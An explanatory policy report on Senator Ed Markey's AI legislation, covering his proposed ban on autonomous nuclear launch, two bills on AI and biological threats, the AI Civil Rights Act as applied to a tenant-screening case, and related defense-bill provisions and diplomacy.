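# Senator Ed Markey's bills on autonomous nuclear launch, AI biosecurity and civil rights

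## Markey's career and what he says about AI risk

Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts, has been writing bills on artificial intelligence since before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. By July 2026 he had written close to a dozen, most of them stuck in Congress, according to The Next Web's *A US senator has a plan to make AI answer*. One would require meaningful human control over nuclear weapons, meaning that a person must control the choice of target and the use of the weapon. Others deal with AI's possible role in making biological weapons, algorithms that score would-be tenants, chatbots that befriend children, and AI data centers. Markey has also fought federal attempts to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

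### From the nuclear freeze to the Senate

Markey first won a seat in the Massachusetts legislature while Richard Nixon was president. He moved to the US House of Representatives in 1976 and to the Senate after a special election in 2013 (Roll Call, *Markey coasts to victory over Moulton in Massachusetts primary*, 2026). Two parts of that career bear on his AI bills.

Markey had worked on controlling nuclear weapons for about forty years when he proposed in 2023 to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In the early 1980s he was a leader in the House of the nuclear freeze campaign, a mass movement that wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not.

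Markey has also worked on communications law. He helped write the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which rewrote the federal rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. According to Saxena (2026), in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act*, his part in it included E-Rate, which supports internet access for schools and libraries and gives larger discounts to those serving low-income communities. Saxena also lists him among the House members who wrote the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13.

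COPPA is probably the better guide to how his AI bills work. It lets companies run websites for children but sets conditions on what they do with the data. Most of the AI bills likewise let a company sell or use a system as long as it tells people about it, tests it, or lets a person overrule it. The exception is the nuclear bill, which is closer to a flat ban.

In 2026 Markey, then 80, faced a primary challenge from Representative Seth Moulton, a 47-year-old Democrat who made the senator's age the center of his campaign. Markey won the September 1 primary by 64.9% to 35.1% with about 96% of ballots counted, according to Lee (2026), *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*. At the last debate before the primary, Markey "struggled to answer" when asked whether he used AI himself, according to the Washington Examiner's *Markey fumbles question about AI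 as Moulton paints need for new generation*. Roll Call reported his reply that he used "whatever is inside my iPhone or my iPad." Moulton turned the clip into an advertisement and argued that Markey did not grasp the technology. The answer is fair evidence about how Markey uses his devices, but weaker evidence about his legislation, which has to be judged on its text.

On November 3, Markey defeated the Republican John Deaton, a lawyer and former Marine (WAMC, *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid*, 2026), winning 63% of the vote (Ruiz-Macias, *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*, 2026). He has pledged that this six-year term will be his last, which gives him three more Congresses to pass the bills he has written.

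### How a Senate bill moves

Any senator can introduce a bill, which the Senate then sends to the committee that handles its subject. Sanders (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a draft bill by the Vermont independent Bernie Sanders, includes the standard formula for this step, "read twice and referred to the Committee on," with the committee's name left blank. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides whether the members ever vote on a bill, and most bills go no further. To become law, a bill has to pass the Senate and the House in identical form and then get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, all within one two-year Congress. When a Congress ends, its unfinished bills expire, including any that only one chamber has passed, and a sponsor who still wants one has to reintroduce it. The present Congress ends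 on January 3, 2027. A senator can also try to attach a bill's text to a larger bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. For anything military, the usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. In July 2023 Markey's office said that he had filed more than a dozen amendments to it, including one based on his nuclear bill, Fox News (2023) reported. The Senate adopts only some of the amendments that its members file, and negotiators for the two chambers can still soften or drop those.

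### Warnings about weapons, 2023 to 2026

Markey's best-known early warnings about AI are about war. In April 2023, when he and three House members introduced the nuclear bill, he said humans had to stay "in the loop" on decisions to use deadly force, above all with the most dangerous weapons. The phrase comes from the Pentagon, whose policy already required a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fox News explained that the bill would have turned that policy into law.

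His language was stronger in July, near the anniversary of the first nuclear test. Markey said that Robert Oppenheimer had watched that explosion 78 years before, and that the country now faced "a new kind of nuclear threat" in the militarization of ever more powerful AI systems. He said Congress had to act to "keep AI away from the nuclear button before it's too late." Although the systems' growing power was part of what worried him, his remedy restricted what the armed forces may hand over to a machine and put no limit on what AI developers may build.

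Markey returned to the subject of weapons in February 2026, this time siding with an AI company. The Department of Defense wanted its AI contractors to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held out for limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department threatened to cancel its contract, label it a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry. On February 27, the day of the Department's deadline, Markey and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Markey's office said the letter called on the Department to end an "intimidation campaign" and negotiate in good faith with all the AI contractors. The letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) calls the safeguards Anthropic wanted to keep "basic"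 and the threats "a chilling abuse of government power."

The Department said the same day that it would go ahead. In *Markey demands immediate congressional action to reverse DOD designation of Anthropic* (2026), a statement from his office, Markey called the label an attempt "to destroy an American AI company." He was defending two restrictions on military AI that the company had written. That does not really conflict with the program he released less than five months later, subtitled "Taking Power Back from Big Tech."

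### The AI Accountability Agenda

That program is the fullest statement of what Markey wants done about AI. He released it on July 10, 2026, and Senator Markey's office (2026) described it as a set of proposals to protect communities from the "immediate harms" of AI. In the same release, Markey complained that the conversation about AI "has been about what's next" for too long, when people needed answers about the present. He was criticizing the industry and its promises of breakthroughs. He did not mention the researchers who warn of future catastrophe, so the remark should not be read as dismissing them.

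The *AI Accountability Agenda* of Senator Markey's office has six headings, with bills under each:

- Giving the Power Back to Workers. The No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying primarily on automated systems to hire, fire or promote; the Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit the personal data they collect on employees; and the Warehouse Worker Protection Act would prohibit dangerous speed quotas.
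- Protecting the Privacy and Safety of Children and Teens, with one bill on chatbots and another that would extend COPPA's protections to teenagers.
- Keeping Civil Rights Safe from AI Bias. The main bill is the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require independent audits of algorithms that help make important decisions about people.
- Putting Humans First in Healthcare. The Right to Override Act would make hospitals and health plans provide a way for a human to overrule an AI decision, and would protect staff who disagree with one.
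- Safeguarding Against Energy and Environmental Impacts from Data Centers, with a bill on reporting and another on federal certificates.
- Sharing the AI Wealth. The Equal Tax Act would tax investment income at the same rate as wages for people who make more than $1 million.

Nearly every chapter centers on someone's bad experience. A 63-year-old Army veteran learned from an automated email in 2021 that he had lost his job as a delivery driver, and when he tried to appeal, he got more automated emails. In California, an AI system flagged a cancer patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A nurse with fifteen years' experience was sure the alert was wrong, but hospital rules required her to act on it unless a physician approved an override, and she risked punishment if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, which added to the bill and carried some risk of infection, and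 the patient did not have sepsis.

These stories show that such things happen, but not how often. In both, software made a decision about someone and the people affected could not get a human to change it, which is what Markey thinks is wrong. Several of his bills would give people recourse to human judgment. The No Robot Bosses Act would let a worker appeal to a human, the AI Civil Rights Act would let a rejected applicant do the same, and the Right to Override Act would have let the nurse use her own judgment. These provisions resemble the demand for a human in the loop in nuclear launch decisions.

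Other parts of the agenda match remedies to threats less closely. In the chapter on workers, Senator Markey's office warns that companies could use AI to eliminate millions of jobs, which it calls a longer-term threat. But the three bills in that chapter, at least as the agenda describes them, govern how employers treat the workers they still have, and none deals with job losses. The Equal Tax Act comes closer, since it would take a larger share of the fortunes that founders and early investors may make from AI. But it is a general tax bill and would apply equally to a fortune made in real estate.

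The agenda omits the nuclear bill and the bills on AI and biological threats, which are the parts of Markey's work that deal with mass death. His office gives no reason, though the bills may not have fit a program about immediate harms. The omission does not necessarily mean he had lost interest, since the dispute over Anthropic and autonomous weapons had taken place that same winter.

Markey explained his agenda in an interview with the Guardian, which The Next Web summarized. He cited his father, who lost a finger to a factory machine before modern safety laws. In his account, technology keeps advancing faster than the rules meant to contain it, and AI is the latest case. He also said that every American was entitled to the safeguards and that a patchwork of state rules "would leave too many people exposed." Opponents of state AI laws also complain of a patchwork, but Markey wants Congress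 to add its own protections and leave the states free to regulate.

By December Markey was comparing AI to the internet instead of the factory. In a keynote on December 1, 2026, at Broadband and AI in the Next Congress, an event at the National Press Club in Washington, he said lawmakers faced the question they had once faced with broadband: "Will this revolution benefit everyone or just the companies that stand to profit?" Saxena reports that he also called the midterm elections a referendum on AI and its data centers, and predicted that voters would be unsatisfied if their representatives had nothing to show them in two years. His own race is poor support for the referendum claim, since Ruiz-Macias describes a campaign about the $14 billion Markey had secured for Massachusetts, worker protections and opposition to President Trump, with his opponents attacking his age.

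### Superintelligence and the pace of development

Markey has said little that is easy to find about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), humans losing control of AI systems, or slowing AI development. The agenda comes closest to discussing a slowdown when it cites a YouGov poll in which 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. His office uses the figure to argue that Congress must regulate now. No bill in the agenda would limit how capable AI systems may become or how fast companies may improve them.

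In September 2026 two other progressives, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders had earlier drafted the moratorium bill, which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards, whereas Markey's proposal would let builders go ahead once they met federal standards. Sanders backed Markey in the primary, but that doesn't show whether Markey supports banning superintelligence, and his view remains unclear.

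## The bills on AI in nuclear launch and biological threats

Markey introduced one bill on AI and nuclear weapons and two on AI and biological threats in 2023, and none of them became law. The nuclear bill would have barred the government from letting AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. The biological bills would have ordered the health department to study and plan for biological threats involving AI. Congress has since taken up parts of the nuclear proposal in its annual defense bills, first as a statement of policy and then, in a 2026 draft, as a ban.

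### The text of the nuclear bill

Markey announced the nuclear bill in April 2023 and introduced it on May 1 as S. 1394. His cosponsors were Sanders and the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley. House supporters included the Republican Ken Buck of Colorado and the Democrats Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia.

The bill never left committee. ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists only its introduction and its referral to the Committee on Armed Services, both on the same day. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, marks it as defunct. Some websites mistakenly say that it passed, perhaps because a later provision on the same subject did.

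The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) opens with nine findings that give the reasons for the ban. Some rest on the law of war. One quotes a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, which argued that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. Others show that the US government already accepted the principle behind the ban. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The bill then states a "sense of Congress," a formal opinion without legal force, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

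The bill's binding provision would have barred the government from spending money in any year to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control, either to launch a nuclear weapon or to "select or engage targets" for a launch. Congress often restrains the military this way because the Constitution gives it control of federal spending. The restriction covered only use, so it would not have stopped the Pentagon from researching or building such a system.

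The ban's reach depends on two definitions. The first, taken from a Pentagon directive, defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The second defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the "time, location, and manner of use." Together, the definitions would let the Pentagon use a system capable of acting alone, as long as a person, not necessarily the president, made those choices. The bill leaves open how much time or information that person needs for their control to count as meaningful.

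### If the warning is false

Suppose software misreads sensor data, reports incoming missiles and recommends a retaliatory strike. The president believes the report and orders the strike, and officers carry it out.

The bill's text does not cover this case. The ban applies only to autonomous weapons systems, and a program that reads sensors and gives advice does not attack anything. Even if the warning software and the missiles counted as one system, the president decided to strike and chose when, which is human control as the bill defines it. The president acted on false information, but the bill sets no requirements for the information behind a decision.

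Target selection is less clear, because the bill does not specify whether a human controls the selection when software also draws up the target list and the president approves it within a few minutes. In any case, the ban would apply only if the planning software belonged to a system able to attack on its own, and a program that sends its list to a president for approval probably doesn't.

The Pentagon policy quoted in the findings of S. 1394 goes further than the bill's ban. It keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president, which surely include reporting an attack. The ban would not stop the Pentagon from automating that work. A person can matter a great deal at that stage. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw his computers report several American missiles and correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

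Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed broader wording in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would set rules for weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action." Operators would have to analyze the software's output, and the system would have to show them the quality of its data in close to real time. Those duties directly address bad advice, but Schiff's bill also applies only to weapon systems, so a separate early-warning network might still fall outside it.

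### Two objections to the ban

The bill can be criticized as redundant because Pentagon policy already required human involvement in launch decisions, but an administration can rewrite its own policy, while only Congress can repeal a law. The difference matters more now that the Department of Defense wants its AI contractors to allow their systems to be used for "all lawful purposes," because a use that violates only a policy might still be lawful. A law could also help American diplomats ask other countries for the same promise. One of the bill's findings cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that wanted the United States to affirm its policy publicly and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

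The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the greater danger may be machines that give bad advice to the people who decide. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, warned in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, that AI could speed up nuclear operations until people no longer properly oversaw the key decisions or the plans behind them. He quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who had said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. The remark makes the false-warning case more plausible, though it does not show that AI now issues attack warnings or proposes strikes.

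A defender of the bill can reply that a ban on machine launch requires the military to give up very little and rules out the most extreme case. Advice from software is harder to legislate about, since software that might mislead a president might also catch a false alarm. That is a fair reply, but it means the ban offers little protection against the errors Kimball fears. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if governments back it with operational safeguards.

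### Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA

Congress passed its first provision on the subject in December 2024, as Section 1638 of the defense policy law for fiscal 2025. Lieu's office says Lieu and Markey authored it, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). Encode's statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* names both men and Representative Sara Jacobs as the provision's champions. Encode lobbied for the provision and says it helped develop key parts.

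AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which begins with a sense of Congress that AI could improve planning and make early warning networks more secure, but that its use calls for particular care. Congress then declares it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The policy covers how the weapons work, the checks that an order comes from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

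Unlike S. 1394, which would have been binding, Section 1638 only states policy. Its title begins with "Sense of Congress," its operative words are "should not," and it withholds no money, gives no official a duty and sets no penalty. The law firm K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) likewise puts it under "Congressional Perspectives on AI" and describes it as advice to take care. Encode's claim that the measure "ensures" human control of the final authorization is too strong.

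A statement of policy is still useful because officials who wanted to take humans out of the process would have to explain the departure from declared US policy, and members of Congress could press them on it. But the section does not clearly cover the false-warning case either, because the human action it protects is the *execution* of the president's decision, which humans did carry out in that case.

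In *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, asked Congress to extend the policy to every strategic decision about escalating the violence in a theater of war. The group was willing to let AI choose a target but not start a war. Markey's bill would have left both decisions to humans when nuclear weapons were involved.

### The fiscal 2027 draft

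In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The magazine noted that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck had sought such a ban in 2023. Most of the draft's language on military AI follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

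The committee left out the other half of Markey's proposal, a ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had included one in her bill on June 2. Her text (U.S. Senate, 2026) also has a category of "high-consequence" uses of AI that includes nuclear command and control and "decision support in time-sensitive operations." Software that reports an attack and recommends a response would fit that description well. The committee's ban probably would not cover such software, because the president would still decide whether to launch. The draft would also set up a repository of system failures and near misses, which might help more because it could expose a faulty program before anyone relied on it in a crisis.

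The draft also authorizes work on two new theater-range nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), which is awkward for Markey as a former leader of the nuclear freeze campaign. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9. Warren and Gillibrand voted against it, but the bill covers the whole military, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of the AI language.

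Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on July 14 in protest at the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The vote to take it up was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists documents for the House bill but no final text from the two chambers. The launch ban remains a committee proposal until they agree on one.

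### The letter about Xi Jinping

On September 15, 2026, Lieu and Markey wrote to President Trump, who was about to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. IANS reported that they asked Trump to get Xi to commit China "to the same principle that the United States already follows." They did not accuse China of letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

In their letter, Lieu and Markey made American law sound firmer than it is. They wrote that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise the principle of a human in the loop, citing Section 1638. That section uses the weaker phrase "should not" and does not mention a human in the loop.

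The request had some precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lieu and Markey were in effect asking Xi to tell Biden's successor roughly the same thing. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) also mentioned both Biden and China when it described the policy in Section 1638.

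Trump and Xi agreed at their September meeting to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, that covers nuclear launch and much more than Lieu and Markey had asked for. But neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Being "involved" is also a weaker standard than meaningful human control, and the president in the false-warning case would easily meet it. There is no sign that the letter influenced the result.

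### The bills on biological threats

Markey introduced his two bills on biological threats on July 18, 2023, with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who sat with him on the Senate's health committee. The first, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399), is directed at the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the official in the Department of Health and Human Services who prepares for health emergencies. That official would have to assess whether advances in AI, including open-source models and large language models, could help someone develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons, on purpose or by accident. The official would also have to carry out broadly worded "strategic initiatives or activities" to address the question.

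The reporting duty is weaker than the sponsors suggested. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Senator Ted Budd's office, describes an assessment followed by a report to Congress. Under the bill, the official's work "may include" regular monitoring of catastrophic biological risks and a summary of the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, which the department sends to Congress every four years. The bill would therefore require the assessment but not the summary. It sets no deadline and provides no money.

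The second bill, S. 2346, is the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act. According to Budd's office, it would require the health secretary to write a strategy for preparing for and responding to the misuse of AI, especially for biological or chemical weapons. It complements the first bill, which is meant to determine how large the danger is, by requiring a plan for how hospitals and health agencies would respond.

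The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) listed four endorsers of the assessment bill, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Markey said the government had "fallen behind before" on the risks of new technologies. A month earlier, he and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan had asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, for a study of the harms of generative AI.

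The evidence available in 2023 was limited. Budd's office cited a study in which AI quickly designed highly toxic compounds. It also cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots told students with no laboratory training about viruses that could cause a pandemic. The exercise did not test whether anyone could make a virus.

Later findings made the question more serious. In spring 2025, Götting and colleagues reported in *Virology Capabilities Test* that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in the experts' own specialties. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Neither finding proves that a novice could succeed, since laboratory work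 also takes materials, manual skill and many attempts, but models have improved a great deal since then.

A government assessment could add to tests like these because companies mostly examine their own models and choose their own thresholds, while a federal official could compare models from different companies and draw on secret intelligence. The results could also guide decisions about vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance, which would be useful against both natural outbreaks and biological weapons.

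S. 2399 provides for an assessment but gives the official no power to demand access to a model, delay its release or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. If the assessment found a serious danger, Congress or the president would still have to act on it. Developers release new models every few months, so a summary that appears once every four years, if at all, would quickly be out of date.

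AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* marks S. 2399 as defunct, and S. 2346 expired with the same Congress. It is unclear whether any of the bills' language entered later pandemic preparedness legislation, or whether either senator has reintroduced them.

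## The AI Civil Rights Act and the earlier bills on algorithms and facial recognition

Markey's first broad bill on algorithms was the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, which he and Representative Doris Matsui of California introduced in May 2021 and again in July 2023. The bill, which dealt with discrimination by online platforms, would have barred companies from using personal information to discriminate in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance or health care, or to cheat people out of their right to vote. According to a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which backed the bill, platforms would also have had to disclose how they moderate content and target advertisements, and companies would have had to review AI systems before releasing them. Neither version became law, and the second expired in January 2025.

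The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and similar tools until Congress passed a law allowing their use. It would also withhold some federal grants from states and cities that did not adopt a similar moratorium. Markey introduced it in June 2020 with Senator Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley. It was reintroduced in 2021 and 2023, and the last version also expired in January 2025. Before the first bill, Markey had already spent months writing to Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face-search tool for police. In his first letter, in January 2020, he asked which agencies used the tool and how the company had tested it for accuracy and bias. His later letters that year were about possible sales to foreign governments and police use of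 the tool at protests. A single senator cannot compel a company to answer, and in February 2022 Markey and three colleagues wrote to federal departments instead, asking them to stop using Clearview.

### The AI Civil Rights Act and a renter's case

The AI Civil Rights Act would cover almost any business that uses AI to help make important decisions about people. Markey introduced it as S. 5152 on September 24, 2024, with Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, and it died in committee, according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill*. He reintroduced it as S. 3308 on December 2, 2025, with four cosponsors, and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 6356. All the sponsors are Democrats. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action on the Senate bill since its referral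 to the Commerce Committee. LegiScan also showed the House bill still in committee.

Markey's agenda uses the case of an unnamed Massachusetts renter to illustrate the need for the bill. She is Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. In spring 2021 she applied for an apartment managed by Metropolitan Management Group, which turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. According to Markey's office, she appealed with references from two landlords showing that she had paid rent on time for 16 straight years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

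Louis and another renter sued in 2022. District Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2023) described how the renters alleged the system worked. The score ran from 200 to 800 and drew on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. It ignored the voucher, even though the housing authority paid the voucher's share of the rent directly to the landlord. Each landlord chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated the scores.

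SafeRent settled for up to $2.275 million and, as Fortune (2024) noted, admitted no fault. No court decided whether the score discriminated, so the case can illustrate what the bill would have required, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

### What the bill covers and forbids

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) defines a covered algorithm as a process that uses AI, or techniques of "similar or greater complexity," to make a consequential decision or help a person make one. An action is consequential if it is likely to materially affect someone's access to such things as housing, work, credit or health care, or the cost or terms of that access. The list also includes policing and elections.

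A refusal to rent clearly qualifies. The SafeRent Score probably does too, though the company could argue that its formula for weighing credit records is too simple to count as AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce the law, could settle the question by adding other kinds of software to the definition. SafeRent, as the "developer," and Metropolitan, as the "deployer," would each have their own duties.

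Neither could sell or use the score in a way that discriminates, including through disparate impact, which is harm that falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A company could defend a disparity by showing that its practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, but it would still lose if another practice could serve that purpose with a smaller disparity. SafeRent might say that credit history helps predict missed rent, and Louis might answer that a score that counted the voucher would predict it just as well and turn away fewer Black applicants.

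Louis already had much of this protection. The federal Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact by race, and Massachusetts law also forbids discrimination against people who pay with vouchers. The federal act does not protect voucher holders, but S. 3308 covers "source of income," so it would give them that protection nationwide when an algorithm is involved.

The bill would also settle two arguments that SafeRent raised in court. The company said the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the decisions. Kelley disagreed and let the case proceed, but she noted that a Connecticut court had just ruled for the same company, under its former name, after a trial about a different screening service. The plaintiffs there had not proved that the company made housing unavailable. S. 3308 explicitly applies to developers. SafeRent also argued that credit history was only one part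 of the score and might not have caused any disparity. The bill would let a renter challenge the whole score as a single practice unless the company proved that the score's parts were separable.

### Testing before and after release

Before selling or using a covered algorithm, each company would judge for itself whether harm was plausible. If it decided harm was not plausible, it would send its reasons to the FTC and could go ahead. Otherwise, it would have to hire an independent auditor who had no part in building the algorithm and no financial stake in the company apart from the fee. Senator Markey's office says that the bill requires independently audited assessments, but this leaves out the first step, where a careless company could wrongly rule out harm and never hire an auditor.

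SafeRent would have had trouble justifying that. The renters' complaint cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. An auditor would have had to examine SafeRent's data, how the company had tested the score on different groups, and alternatives that might do less harm. Metropolitan would have needed a separate audit of how it planned to use the score, including whether it needed a score. Both companies would also have had to consult the communities affected, take reasonable steps against any harm the auditors found, and certify that the score was unlikely to have a disparate impact. Existing housing law required none of this testing, though it let Louis sue after she had lost the apartment.

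Once the score was in use, Metropolitan would have had to check every year whether it had harmed anyone and, if so, pay for another audit. SafeRent would have received a summary and reviewed it along with the summaries from its other customers. The companies would have sent the full reports to the FTC and published summaries.

Those reports could have helped Louis. When Metropolitan asked the judge to dismiss the case, it objected that the complaint contained nothing about the people who had applied to its property. The bill would have required Metropolitan to look for that evidence itself. Without such a law, Louis could get it only by suing.

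### Notice, appeal and lawsuits

When Louis first encountered the algorithm, Metropolitan would have had to give her a notice of no more than 500 words about it and her rights. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already gave her some right to notice. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report has to name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can dispute errors. But disputing errors does not help much if the debts are real and the problem is that the formula leaves out the voucher. S. 3308 would not guarantee her an explanation either. It would only require the FTC to study whether companies could provide them.

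The right to appeal to a human might have made more difference. Monica Douglas, the other renter in the lawsuit, also had a voucher and was at first denied an apartment because of her SafeRent Score. Her landlord accepted appeals, and she got the apartment with help from a housing group. No general law required Louis's private landlord to offer her an appeal. S. 3308 would give the FTC two years to decide when companies must offer one and when people may opt out of the algorithm. The commission could take practicality into account, so the strength of the right would depend on its rules.

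The FTC would enforce the law by treating violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and it could hire up to 500 more people for the work. State attorneys general could seek the greater of $15,000 per violation or 4% of a company's average annual revenue. People like Louis would have a private right of action, so they could sue without waiting for the government, and a court could award them the greater of three times their losses or $15,000 per violation. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these cases out of court.

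Louis could already sue under housing law, and her suit led to a settlement. It included up to $1.175 million for renters the company's score had shut out, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Under the bill, 79 awards of $15,000 would have exceeded that amount. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless civil rights experts validated its model. That validation is close to the audit that S. 3308 would require of everyone. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reported that landlords who order a score must now certify that the applicant has no voucher.

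### What changed between the versions

The structure of the bill stayed the same, but the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) differs from S. 3308 in several details:

- The 2024 text covered software that helped create any information related to a consequential action. The 2025 text says the information must be "an integral part" of the action. Both cover software that "facilitates human decision making," so the change may not exclude much.
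- The ban now applies to a disparate impact that "prevents" equal enjoyment of something. The earlier text had no such verb, and a court might read the new one as a higher bar.
- The new version protects people on the basis of immigration and marital status, and it exempts security research and noncommercial research.
- Companies would keep their audit records for ten years instead of five.
- The 2024 text disqualified any auditor with a contract with the company, which, read literally, ruled out every auditor a company might hire. The 2025 text makes an exception for the auditing contract.

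A deployer's duties cover only commercial uses, so they would mostly not apply to an agency running its own software, though they would apply to a company that built the software for the agency. Markey's Eliminating BIAS Act, introduced in December 2023, would partly fill that gap by requiring every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI to have a civil rights office working on AI bias.

### Objections and replies

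More than 60 organizations endorsed the 2025 bill, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the AFL-CIO labor federation, according to *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Representative Jayapal's office. The list includes no trade group for landlords, lenders or AI developers. The bill has never come close to a vote, and the best-known critics of its ideas have mostly argued about other laws.

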